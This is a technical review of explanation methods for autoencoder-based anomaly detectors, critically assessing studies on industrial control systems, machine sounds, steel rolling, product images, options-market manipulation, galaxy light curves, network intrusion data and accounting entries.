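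Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) followed this up with 18 longer interviews in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*. The practitioners often struggled with tasks after detection, such as diagnosing an alarm. Limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology also kept them from adopting AI. The researchers recommend pilot projects in which operators can try out a model and see how it works.

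### Work since 2024

Later studies have tried to improve Shapley values for plant data by grouping readings. *ShaTS* (2025) computes them for whole components or stages of SWaT and compares the results with ordinary SHAP. When the attacker manipulated a pump in the first stage, both methods ranked the pump first, but the grouped method gave it 82.1 percent of the attribution and ordinary SHAP gave it 11.6 percent. When the attacker manipulated a valve in the fifth stage, neither method ranked the valve first. The grouped method ranked the fifth stage highest, with 31.6 percent, whereas ordinary SHAP ranked the first stage highest, with 39.4 percent. Identifying the right part of the plant may be a more realistic goal than identifying the valve.

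Mishra and colleagues replace one sensor's readings at a time with readings from normal windows in which the other sensors behaved similarly. The attribution of sensor j is the average drop in the anomaly score f:

φⱼ = (1/K) Σ [ f(W) − f(W with sensor j taken from W′) ],

where W is the flagged window and the sum runs over the K most similar normal windows W′. They used K = 3 and searched for similar windows in a compressed representation of the data, which came either from a variational autoencoder or from UMAP, a method for mapping data into fewer dimensions. The table shows the average share of truly manipulated components among the top three and top ten on SWaT, with a variational autoencoder as the detector.

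| Method | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Similar windows, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.638 |
| Similar windows, autoencoder | 0.537 | 0.694 |

A random order of 51 components would average 0.059 and 0.196, so Kernel SHAP was no better than guessing here. With a plain autoencoder as the detector, the share in the top three was 0.097 for Kernel SHAP and 0.425 for the best version of the new method. Mishra and colleagues did not include a raw-error ranking, so it is unclear how much of the gain an operator could have had from that ranking alone. Their method may also work less well late in an attack, when the other sensors have reacted and no normal window resembles the flagged one.

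They also measured how early and how steadily a method ranks a correct component in its top three. The score is the harmonic mean of two parts. The first is 1 minus the fraction of the attack that passes before a correct component first enters the top three. The second is the fraction of the attack during which one is there. If a correct component first appears a quarter of the way through and the top three contains one for half of the attack, the parts are 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.6. On SWaT, the new method scored 0.50, ShaTS 0.42 and Kernel SHAP 0.06.

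Mishra and colleagues then applied the method to a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, using autoencoders as detectors. They report that the method consistently found the causes of both expert-labelled anomalies and artificial ones they had added, but they give no hit rates for the furnace.

The plant's reaction to an attack remains a difficulty for newer detectors. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) follows SWaT attacks over time using a network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the network relates one component to another. In an attack on two chemical analysers, the analysers dominated the graph of these weights throughout, but a flow sensor became more and more prominent. The study concludes that such graphs show how an anomaly spreads but do not reliably establish the physical chain of causes, especially once controllers respond.

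Waiting can also help determine whether a deviation comes from an attack at all. In a simulation of oilfield sensors, the method in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) mislabelled 58 percent of attacks as faults or environmental effects at the time of the alarm. Six hours later, it labelled 73 percent of them correctly. Under the study's assumed costs, acting on the most likely label at the time of the alarm cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm.

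In *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis*, Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026) learn the normal range of each sensor's behaviour separately for each combination of actuator states, since a rising tank level is normal when the inlet valve is open but suspicious when it is closed. A language model then uses the violated ranges to suggest possible diagnoses and checks for the operator to carry out. If the current state matches no known combination well, the system marks the case as ambiguous.

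Some recent papers still rely on single examples. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a SHAP plot of one confirmed attack window as confirmation that its detector located the attack correctly. In the plot, the attacked level sensors and nearby pumps have the largest values. Raw errors also looked reliable in early case studies, before Fung and colleagues tested them on the full set of manipulations.

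## Machine sounds, steel rolling and images: testing explanations for faithfulness

Fung and colleagues could measure localization because they knew which value each attacker had replaced. Factories rarely have records of what caused an anomaly, so researchers often test faithfulness instead. They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest, run the detector again and measure how far the anomaly score falls, as Antwarg and colleagues did with card transactions and network records. The result depends on the replacement values, and an explanation can pass the test without identifying the fault.

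### What replaces the highlighted features

The example of the two thermometers shows how much the replacement matters. Their readings are 5 and 1, and the score is 8. The table gives the score after replacing one reading.

| Replacement value | First reading replaced | Second reading replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3, the PCA reconstruction | 2 | 2 |

An explanation that names the first thermometer passes the test when the replacement value is 0 and fails when it is 5. When it is 3, the two thermometers tie.

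In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods by how quickly the classifier's output fell as they replaced the pixels each method rated most important, and the ranking depended on what they replaced the pixels with. They proved that this happens even in linear models. Setting a feature to zero changes a linear model's output by the feature's weight times its value, which favours integrated gradients, whereas adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which favours plain gradients.

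They also found a trade-off between removing information from a picture and keeping it natural. For an anomaly detector, an unnatural replacement can be a new anomaly, like the blank patch in the wire mesh.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the highlighted features, while sufficiency measures how well those features alone preserve it. Suppose a detector's score is the largest error in a picture, and the two regions with the largest errors have errors of 10 and 9. Keeping only the first region preserves the full score, but removing it lowers the score by only 1. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that the two criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers should justify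 their choice of criterion by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Good localization does not establish faithfulness either. Akter et al. (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that a heat map can overlap a tumour better without the classifier relying more on the tumour.

### A wood planer and two autoencoders

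In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on recordings of an industrial wood planer, a machine that smooths boards. They trained on 4,327 normal ten-second recordings and tested on 3,235 other recordings, 105 of which contained a broken, stuck or uneven board. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of the loudness of 80 frequency bands at 401 moments.

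Their two detectors have the same architecture, a convolutional autoencoder with skip connections, which carry detail from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the most compressed form. The standard version learns to rebuild the whole spectrogram. The masked version receives a spectrogram with 30 percent of its area hidden in small patches, and training minimizes the error on the hidden patches only:

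L = Σ Mᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − X̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ Mᵢⱼ,

where X is the spectrogram, X̂ is the rebuilt version and M is 1 for hidden pixels and 0 for visible ones. After training, the masked autoencoder receives complete spectrograms, and its anomaly score is the error over the whole picture.

Elrashid and colleagues applied six explanation methods to both detectors. The error map shows each pixel's squared error, so it ranks the pixels by raw error. Saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP all use the gradient of the mean squared error with respect to the pixels. Grad-CAM sums the outputs of the encoder's last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients. Its maps are coarse because that layer has fewer positions than the spectrogram.

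For the faithfulness test, they replaced the highlighted parts with the detector's own reconstruction, as an estimate of what normal operation would have sounded like. The faithfulness score is

FF = max(1 − error after replacement / error before, 0).

If the error falls from 10 to 4, the score is 0.6. One version of the test replaced only the time frames where the explanation peaked. The other replaced every full second that contained a peak and overlapped an interval that listeners had marked as anomalous. The second version partly measures agreement with the listeners, because more of the anomaly is replaced when the explanation peaks in more of the marked seconds.

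They also measured that agreement directly, on 46 recordings in which annotators had marked the audible anomalies. They used an F-score, which counted both marked seconds without a peak and unmarked seconds with one as errors.

| Measure | Standard autoencoder | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Detection AUC, main run | 0.916 | 0.902 |
| Detection AUC, mean of five runs | 0.885 ± 0.032 | 0.864 ± 0.048 |
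| Best F-score | 0.55 (error map) | 0.63 (saliency map) |

The masked autoencoder had the higher faithfulness score for every method and every peak threshold, and its error map scored highest when only the strongest peaks counted. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP were more faithful than saliency maps and SmoothGrad but matched the marked intervals less precisely. Grad-CAM did worst overall.

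The F-scores are probably somewhat optimistic because they are the best across six methods and a range of thresholds, chosen on the same 46 recordings. The annotators also left out recordings in which the anomaly was hard to hear. The F-score ignores frequency, so a map that peaks at the right second but the wrong pitch can still score well. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) addresses this for machine sounds by altering separate frequency bands and measuring the detector's response.

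### What masking changes

A standard autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, and skip connections make copying easier, so it may copy anomalous sounds too. A masked autoencoder's training error is measured only on hidden patches, which it has to infer from the surrounding sound. It is therefore more likely to rebuild an anomaly as the normal sound that would fit there.

This would improve both measures. The error grows where the anomaly is, which moves the peaks into the marked intervals. The reconstruction also contains less of the anomaly, so inserting the reconstruction lowers the error further. The improvement would then come from the detector rather than the explanation methods, which fits the finding that all six improved together.

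The same training may weaken detection. Surrounding sound cannot predict every normal variation, so some normal recordings may get higher errors. The detector is also used on complete spectrograms after training only on incomplete ones. But the evidence for weaker detection is itself weak, since the difference of 0.021 between the five-run averages is smaller than the variation between runs. The main run may also overstate the masked version's performance, because Elrashid and colleagues chose its mask from ten settings by AUC. Calculating AUC requires anomalies, and only the test recordings contain any.

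The test itself favours the error map, as PCA shows. Replacing feature i with its rebuilt value lowers the PCA score by

(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² · (2 − c̃ᵢᵢ),

where c̃ᵢᵢ is the same share as in the reconstruction-based contribution and lies between 0 and 1. The squared error therefore largely determines the result. Take the point (2, 0) again, where normal data satisfy x₁ = 2·x₂ and feature 1 has jumped from 0 to 2. Replacing the healthy feature 2 lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.032, a faithfulness of 0.96. Replacing the faulty feature 1 lowers it only to 0.512, a faithfulness of 0.36. The test prefers the wrong feature because smearing put the larger error there.

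### Steel rolling and the advantage of SHAP

A cold rolling mill thins steel strip by pressing it between a series of rollers. Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, simulated a mill with four pairs of rollers and 42 variables, including forces, speeds and motor currents. About 3 percent of their 20,000 data points contained one of four problems: extra roll friction, a worn bearing, an inefficient motor or an abnormal plan for reducing the strip's thickness. Of the eight detectors tested, a plain autoencoder performed best. It found 74 percent of the anomalies, and 76 percent of its alerts were correct.

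They then compared Kernel SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, which, like ARCANA, search for a small repair. To measure faithfulness, they replaced 20 randomly chosen variables with baseline values, recorded the fall in the score, and repeated this 100 times. An explanation did well if the summed attributions of the replaced variables correlated strongly with the falls in the score.

SHAP scored highest for all eight detectors. LIME did poorly on the autoencoders, and counterfactuals did worst on the other detectors. SHAP's explanations also usually changed least when the data point changed slightly. Using 20 background records instead of 100 saved a lot of time without lowering SHAP's faithfulness.

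SHAP has a built-in advantage on this measure. Kernel SHAP fits its attributions so that their sums predict the score after groups of features are replaced, and the faithfulness test checks how well such sums predict changes in the score. Counterfactuals are at a disadvantage because they measure how far each variable must move, not how much the score would fall. Sarpong and Commey describe an extreme case in which the test is whether attributions add up to the change in output, so methods designed to meet that condition pass automatically.

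A high correlation is also weak evidence that an explanation identifies the true fault. The thermometers' Shapley values are 10 and −2 when the reference values are 0, but 0 and 8 when the reference values are 5. The table shows the results of the correlation test for both explanations when the first reading, the second, or both are replaced.

| Explanation (first, second) | Replacement value 0 | Replacement value 5 |
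|---|---|---|
| 10, −2 | 0.98 | −0.63 |
| 0, 8 | −0.47 | 1.00 |

Each explanation scores well when the test uses the same reference value as the explanation, and poorly otherwise. If a heater has warmed the room and the second thermometer is stuck, the first explanation attributes the anomaly to the wrong thermometer and can still score 0.98.

Jakubowski and colleagues could have used the simulation for a better test, because they knew which problem they had put into each data point, but they made little use of this knowledge. For the autoencoders, some SHAP explanations of motor problems concentrated on few variables, which is plausible because such a problem affected only one variable. But an explanation that concentrated on a single wrong variable would score just as well on their measure of compactness, the entropy of the attributions. They did not report how often SHAP ranked the affected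 variable first.

### Alarms that are right for the wrong reason

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended gestures. Researchers use the name for models that give correct answers based on irrelevant features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) looked for this in an autoencoder and two other detectors, using product photographs in which people had outlined every defect. It scored detection by AUC and measured how much each explanation overlapped with the defect, both on a scale of 0 to 100, then subtracted the overlap from the AUC. For photographs of bottles, the autoencoder's AUC was 95.0 and the difference was 69.1, so the overlap was 25.9.

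In one photograph, the bottle had a large contamination at its centre, but the explanation highlighted fine details near the edge. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the autoencoder could reconstruct the contamination more easily than some normal patterns at the edge. Their explanation assigns each pixel its squared error, so it divides the anomaly score among the pixels without approximation.

The overlap measure, cosine similarity, is strict. A map entirely inside the defect but covering only 7 percent of it would also score about 26. The high AUC also complicates the argument. If the errors at the edge had nothing to do with contamination, they could not separate damaged bottles from intact ones so well. The contamination may raise errors elsewhere through smearing, or the photographs of damaged bottles may differ in some other way, and only in the second case would the alarm be independent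 of the damage.

In *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) studied photographs of hazelnuts and screws from the same collection. Their detector is a variational autoencoder trained together with a second network that learns to distinguish its reconstructions from real images. With the threshold chosen on the test images, it classified 90 percent of the hazelnuts and 80 percent of the screws correctly. They used Jaccard similarity to measure how much LIME and SHAP maps overlapped with the outlined defects, choosing for each image the cut-off that gave the map its highest score.

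Some maps still missed the defect. In four screws that the detector had correctly flagged, the highest attributions lay in undamaged areas. In one hazelnut with a cut shell, both methods highlighted the top of the nut, which the autoencoder had reconstructed poorly. Rashid and colleagues conclude that the detector may have flagged such images for the wrong reason.

The maps cannot quite prove this, because they explain a different number from the anomaly score that triggers the alarm. That score is the largest error of any single pixel. For LIME, Rashid and colleagues replaced regions of the image with their reconstruction and measured the mean squared difference from the original image, without running the altered image through the autoencoder. That difference is a sum of the replaced regions' squared errors, so LIME's linear model can match it exactly, and each region's attribution reflects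 only its own total error. A large, slightly blurred area can therefore rank above a small defect that contains the pixel with the largest error.

On another hazelnut, LIME missed a small hole when its regions did not follow the hole's outline. It located the hole better when they did, so part of the error came from the explanation. On a hazelnut with a surface crack, both methods highlighted the crack, but the detector raised no alarm because the score was below the threshold.

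Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, went further and used an explanation to predict a failure. The study appeared in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). One of its detectors, which is not an autoencoder, scores a product photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from similar training photographs. The researchers divided the score among pixels and among levels of detail, from broad shapes to fine grain. Much of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine grain in the background.

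This suggested that the detector would perform worse if the grain disappeared. They tested this by switching to image-resizing software that smooths out fine grain. The share of missed defects rose from 4 to 26 percent, and the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, although the images were better. After they added a blurring step to the detector, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new. This is stronger evidence than a replacement test because the explanation led to a correct prediction about realistic new data.

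### When the autoencoder rebuilds the anomaly

When an autoencoder reconstructs an anomaly well, there is little reconstruction error to use in explaining it. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s as the normal data, compressing each image to two numbers. They then decoded points from areas of the compressed space that contained few or no normal digits. One resulting image resembled no digit, but its reconstruction error was 0.014. The lowest error for a normal image was 8.47, so the detector would rank the decoded image as more normal than every image it had trained on.

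Bouman and Heskes searched for such images deliberately, so the example does not show how often real anomalies go undetected. The problem did not arise in every run. It depended on the random starting weights and on the digits chosen as normal, and sometimes an area of low error vanished after one round of training and reappeared after the next. An engineer with only normal data cannot tell from ordinary tests whether a detector has this flaw, so Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for unwanted areas of low error before using it.

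*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes this flaw and its opposite. Suppose normal points lie on two crossing lines. An autoencoder that learns the whole plane containing the lines also rebuilds every anomaly in that plane. One with too little capacity may keep only what the two lines have in common and rebuild normal points badly. In a photograph, both flaws could occur at once if the autoencoder rebuilt a defect well and a normal edge next to it badly. An accurate error map would then highlight the edge instead of the defect.

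Yamaç and colleagues list masked training among the existing ways to discourage an autoencoder from copying its input. Their method adds disturbances to normal data, trains the autoencoder to return the undisturbed version, and penalizes reconstructions that stay too close to the disturbed input. It protects only against the kinds of disturbance included in training.

Where the true defect is known, an engineer can test whether the detector or the explanation is at fault by repairing the defect in the data and running the detector again. For the contaminated bottle, the engineer would replace the centre of the photograph with clean glass that matches the rest. If the alarm continues, it did not depend on the contamination, and a map that highlights the edge may accurately describe a faulty detector. If the alarm stops, the detector did respond to the contamination, and a map that highlights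 only the edge does not show what caused the alarm.

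## Market surveillance, galaxies and intrusion data: ranking features across many alerts

A reviewer looking at a single alert needs to know what is wrong with that data point. Researchers also combine the attributions of many alerts to learn what a detector usually responds to or which features it doesn't need. The resulting feature ranking depends on how they average the attributions, which alerts they include and which model they explain.

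### From single alerts to a ranking

Most dataset-level rankings use the mean absolute attribution. For m alerts, the importance of feature i is

Iᵢ = (1/m) Σ |φᵢ|,

where φᵢ is the feature's attribution in one alert and the sum runs over the alerts. The SHAP software uses this average by default, according to its guide *bar plot*. Averaging the signed values can give a different order, as two alerts from the pair of thermometers show. The reference values are 0.

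| Readings | Anomaly score | First thermometer | Second thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | 4.5 | −3 | 7.5 |
| Signed average | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Absolute average | – | 5.5 | 3.75 |

The second thermometer leads by signed average and the first by absolute average. The first thermometer's reading lowers the score in the second alert. The signed average subtracts this effect from its contribution of 8 in the first alert, while the absolute average adds it. Signed averages are better for finding which features pushed the scores up, and they add up to the average score of 6.25. Absolute averages measure how much the scores depended on each feature in either direction. They add up to 9.25 here, so they are not shares of the average score.

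Large alerts have more weight in both averages. If both readings in an alert double, its attributions quadruple, so a few extreme alerts can determine the ranking. An average can also mix different kinds of alert. If one sensor causes half of the alerts and another causes the other half, the two may tie in the ranking although they never fail together. For such cases, the SHAP software can produce a separate ranking for each group of data points.

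### Options trading: exact values for three features

In July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025). SEBI accused the American trading firm of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares, to profit from options contracts whose value depends on the index. The order lists 18 days of alleged manipulation. SEBI says that on 15 of them the firm pushed the index one way and then reversed its trades, and that on the other three it pressured prices in the last hour of trading to influence the settlement price.

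Chen and Hybinette tested detectors on these days in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*. Their plain autoencoder takes three features of an option as input each minute: its price, its implied volatility (the size of future price swings that the price implies) and its Delta velocity. Delta is the change in the option's price per unit change in the index, and Delta velocity is how fast a smoothed version of Delta changes. They trained the autoencoder on data from 2022 and set its thresholds on 2023, which contains eight of the listed days. In 2024 it flagged 41 of 209 trading days, including all ten that SEBI had listed.

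Three features have only 2³ = 8 subsets, so Chen and Hybinette computed the Shapley values by evaluating every subset. They explained 64 rows from each alert day, 2,624 in total, and filled in absent features from 64 background rows. This takes about 500 model inputs per explained row, or 1.3 million altogether. Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, and the SHAP documentation recommends exact enumeration only for fewer than about 15 features. Enumeration removes the sampling error of Kernel SHAP, but the results still depend on the choice of background rows.

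Averaging the absolute attributions over a day's 64 rows gives the day's profile, three numbers that show how much the score depended on each feature. Across all alerts, option price accounted for 40.5 percent of the total, implied volatility for 39.0 percent, and Delta velocity, which Chen and Hybinette had designed to capture the manipulation, for only 20.5 percent.

They then compared the profile of each of the 31 unconfirmed days with the average profile of the ten listed days. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the attributions and is 1 if their proportions are identical. The mean similarity was 0.9894, so the profiles were very much alike. Chen and Hybinette consider this consistent with some of the 31 days containing manipulation that SEBI did not list. SEBI examined only the 30 most profitable days minute by minute, so it could have missed manipulation on less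 profitable ones.

The similarity is weak evidence for that possibility, because high values are easy to reach with three non-negative numbers. A day on which all three features contributed equally would have a similarity of 0.965 to the overall shares of 40.5, 39.0 and 20.5 percent. The same detector also selected all 41 days for their large errors, and Chen and Hybinette acknowledge that the profile could be typical of extreme days in general. They report no profiles for days without alerts, which would have shown whether the profile is specific to alerts. Distinguishing manipulation from legitimate turbulence would also require a comparison with flagged days known to have a harmless cause. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed days, 4 and 5 June 2024, coincided with the results of India's general election, and Chen and Hybinette leave open whether manipulation also occurred on those days.

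They did compare the ten listed days with ten alert-free days that had similar volatility, the same weekday and a similar time to the options' expiry. Delta velocity still differed between the two groups. But the detector had flagged every day in one group and none in the other, so its input features were likely to differ in some way. The comparison also used the feature's values, not its attributions.

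The listed days are not settled cases of manipulation either. Jane Street contests the order, and Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that SEBI told an appeals tribunal in October 2026 that the matter was still at the investigative stage. If every unlisted day was normal, 24 percent of the alerts were correct. Chen and Hybinette call this a floor, but it is one only if manipulation really took place on all ten listed days.

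### Galaxies: explaining a substitute model

An active galactic nucleus is the bright centre of a galaxy in which matter falls into a supermassive black hole. Its brightness varies irregularly. In some, called obscured nuclei, dust hides the centre and most of the variation, which makes them hard to tell from ordinary galaxies. In *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders*, De Bonis, De Cicco and colleagues (2025) searched for unusual ones among 20,647 objects that a telescope in Chile had observed over 3.3 years. They described each object by 37 features, most of them summaries of how its brightness changed, and trained an autoencoder that compresses these features to ten numbers.

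With 37 features, exact enumeration would require 137 billion subsets. De Bonis and colleagues took a detour:

1. Compute the autoencoder's reconstruction error for each object.
2. Train a second model, LightGBM, to predict this error from the 37 features. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many decision trees.
3. Apply SHAP to LightGBM.

The detour is fast because of an algorithm from *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), which computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without going through all subsets. But the values are exact only for the substitute. Shapley values are additive, so if e is the autoencoder's error, s is the substitute's prediction and both use the same rule for absent features, then

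φᵢ(s) = φᵢ(e) + φᵢ(s − e).

The algorithm computes the left side. The last term is the attribution of the substitute's mistakes, and its size can't be determined without running the autoencoder. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which uses a substitute in the same way to divide credit among contributors of training data for image generators, also attributes the remaining error to the substitute.

De Bonis and colleagues do not report how well LightGBM predicted the reconstruction error, so the ranking describes a model of unknown accuracy. Even an accurate model could give a misleading ranking. If two features always have equal values in the data and the error depends only on the first, a tree that splits only on the second predicts the error just as well, and SHAP then assigns the first a value of zero. Several of the 37 features are closely related, such as the standard deviation, interquartile range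 and amplitude of the same brightness measurements. Which of them ranks highest may depend on which ones the trees happened to use. Running Kernel SHAP on the autoencoder itself, even for a few dozen objects, would have provided a check.

About 2,400 of the objects had known types, and the autoencoder flagged 272 of these, including 242 active nuclei. For the flagged nuclei, features that measure the strength of the variation had the highest mean absolute SHAP values. For flagged galaxies and stars, the top feature describes how the variation grows with the time between observations, but these rankings are based on only 16 galaxies and 14 stars.

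The researchers then looked at single objects again. For each of the 38 flagged obscured nuclei, they took the feature with the highest SHAP value, judged what it indicated, and noted whether the object's value for that feature was extreme (in the lowest or highest 5 percent).

| What the top feature indicates | Extreme value | Ordinary value |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual colour | 6 | 4 |
| Real variation in brightness | 4 | 4 |
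| Poor fit of a model of the variation | 2 | 4 |
| Gaps or irregular timing in the observations | 2 | 12 |

By this count, 20 of the 38 alerts probably came from the observations or the modelling rather than the nucleus, which is useful to an astronomer deciding where to point a telescope next. In one case, the calculated period of the variation was 0.09 days, although the observations were at least three days apart. Of the 24 objects whose top feature had an ordinary value, 16 fell into the last two rows, so an ordinary value was a warning sign.

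However, the objects are sorted by their top feature, so a different substitute model could move an object to another row. De Bonis and colleagues also suspect that faulty measurements caused one of the unusual colours, and suggest that poor sampling could explain two of the eight cases listed as real variation.

They also used the SHAP rankings to pick 12 features that distinguish flagged from unflagged obscured nuclei. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, predicted the autoencoder's flags about as well from these 12 features as from all 37, with an AUC of 0.956 against 0.962. They chose the 12 using the same objects they tested on, which probably raised the 0.956. The classifier also learned from the autoencoder's decisions, so the result does not show that an autoencoder trained on 12 features would flag the same objects.

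### Intrusion data: selecting features with known attacks

Roshan and Zafar (2021) retrained the autoencoder in *Utilizing XAI Technique to Improve Autoencoder Based Model*. They used CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic with 78 features per record and 14 types of attack. They trained on harmless traffic from a Monday and tested on traffic from a Friday, using 97,718 harmless records and 40,000 from a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic.

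They first trained an autoencoder on all 78 features, then applied Kernel SHAP to its mean squared error for a sample of attack records, with 200 harmless records as the background set. They kept the 30 features with the largest average attributions and trained a new autoencoder on those, again using only harmless traffic. For comparison, they trained a third on 39 features, chosen without attack data by dropping features that correlated strongly with others.

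| Features | AUC | Share of attacks found | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 0.819 | 99% | 55% |
| 39, by correlation | 0.843 | 100% | 62% |
| 30, by SHAP | 0.969 | 99% | 83% |

False alarms fell from about 32,000 to about 8,000. Roshan and Zafar chose each threshold on the test data, so the last two columns are somewhat optimistic, but the AUC does not depend on a threshold.

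Such a gain is plausible because the anomaly score averages the errors of all features, and features that the attack leaves unchanged add only the random variation of normal traffic. If all errors varied equally and independently, and the 30 selected features included all those the attack affects, dropping the other 48 would increase the separation between attacks and normal traffic by a factor of √(78/30), or about 1.6.

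It is unclear how much of the gain is due to SHAP, because Roshan and Zafar did not try the 30 features with the largest raw errors on the same attack records. They argue that smearing can make raw errors misleading. That matters less when the aim is a better detector, since a healthy feature whose error reliably rises during an attack helps to detect it.

A larger problem is that the feature selection uses attack data. Roshan and Zafar call it unsupervised because the autoencoder is trained without labels, but picking out attack records for SHAP requires labels. DDoS was also the only attack in their test, so the result shows that features chosen for one attack help detect that same attack. But the usual reason for training only on normal traffic is to catch attacks nobody has seen before. The new detector would miss an attack that changes only the 48 discarded features.

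Discarding features can also remove the relations an autoencoder relies on. If an engineer kept only one of the two thermometers, the autoencoder could reproduce its reading exactly, and the score would always be 0. A low average SHAP value does not rule out such a loss. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model whose output clearly depends on a feature even though that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. This is possible because SHAP also runs the model on artificial combinations of values, and the model's behaviour there can cancel out its behaviour on real data.

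Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. For the thermometers, the SHAP values of normal pairs are all zero if the background set is also normal. Shuffling combines readings from different moments, and the mismatched pairs show that both thermometers matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's average is small after shuffling, some function that ignores the feature comes close to the model on the shuffled data. The guarantee is loose for datasets with many features, because the bound on the mean squared difference grows with the square of their number. With 78 features and an output between 0 and 1, an average of 0.00001 only guarantees a mean squared difference below about 0.06. The guarantee also applies only to the existing model and does not predict how a retrained autoencoder will perform.

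In a follow-up, *Using Kernel SHAP XAI Method to optimize the Network Anomaly Detection Model*, Roshan and Zafar (2023) selected 40 features and again tested only on DDoS traffic. The AUC rose from 0.803 to 0.95, and the share of correct alerts from 36 to 62 percent. This time the background set consisted of 200 attack records, so the attributions now describe how one attack record differs from other attack records. A feature with the same abnormal value in all of them gets an attribution of zero, even if it is the clearest sign of the attack.

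Selecting features with known attacks is reasonable if the aim is to find more of the same kind, as with gradient fingerprints. A researcher could check whether the selection also helps against new attacks by choosing features with DDoS records and testing the detector on port scans or password guessing, which are also in CICIDS2017. Roshan and Zafar left the rest of the dataset to later work. Until someone runs such a test, it would be safer to use the 30-feature detector alongside the original than to replace the original with it.

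## Accounting entries: what auditors are shown and whether explanations help reviewers

An accounting entry consists mostly of categories, such as the document type, the ledger account and the user who posted it. An autoencoder needs numbers, so engineers give every possible value its own yes-or-no column (one-hot encoding). In *XAI in the Audit Domain* (Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick, 2022), this turned 25 attributes into 357 columns. SHAP then scores columns such as "transaction code 4cc8", whereas an auditor thinks about the transaction code as a whole.

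Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019) note in *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space* that an audit can involve several hundred million entries, and that auditors must be able to defend in court their choice to test one entry and ignore another. They distinguish rare values, which are more often errors than fraud, from rare combinations of common values, which carry a higher risk of fraud because perpetrators try to imitate regular postings.

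### From columns to attributes

Suppose a small ledger has three document types and three accounts. Invoices always go to the purchases account, payments to the bank account and payroll documents to the wages account. One entry then combines a payment with the wages account. An autoencoder might rebuild its six columns like this:

| Attribute | Column | Real value | Rebuilt value | Squared error |
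|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document type | Invoice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Document type | Payment | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Document type | Payroll | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Account | Purchases | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Account | Bank | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Account | Wages | 1 | 0.3 | 0.49 |

The two largest errors reflect a single finding, that the detector predicted the bank account where the entry has the wages account. The method that Antwarg and colleagues used for warranty claims would explain the errors separately, one as a rebuilt value that is too low and the other as a rebuilt value that is too high. In a ledger with hundreds of accounts, a single odd account can produce errors in many columns.

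Müller, Schreyer and colleagues (2022), in *RESHAPE*, add up the errors of all columns that belong to one attribute:

L(a, â) = Σₖ L(oₖ, ôₖ),

where a is the attribute, oₖ is its k-th column, and the hats mark rebuilt values. In the example, the account has an error of 0.86 and the document type 0.14. (Their autoencoders use cross-entropy instead of squared error, but the sum works the same way.) The method then has three steps:

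1. Rank the attributes by their summed errors and keep the top few.
2. For each of these, run SHAP with that attribute's error as the output, so that every attribute gets a share of it.
3. List the attributes that raised the error as contributing and those that lowered it as offsetting.

Because the output is an error and not a rebuilt value, an attribute's own real value can contribute to it. Suppose the account's error is 0.86 for every mismatched pair and 0 for every normal one. The Shapley values for the payment posted to wages then depend on which normal entry supplies the reference values:

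| Reference entry | Document type | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice, purchases | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Payroll, wages | 0.86 | 0 |
| Payment, bank | 0 | 0.86 |

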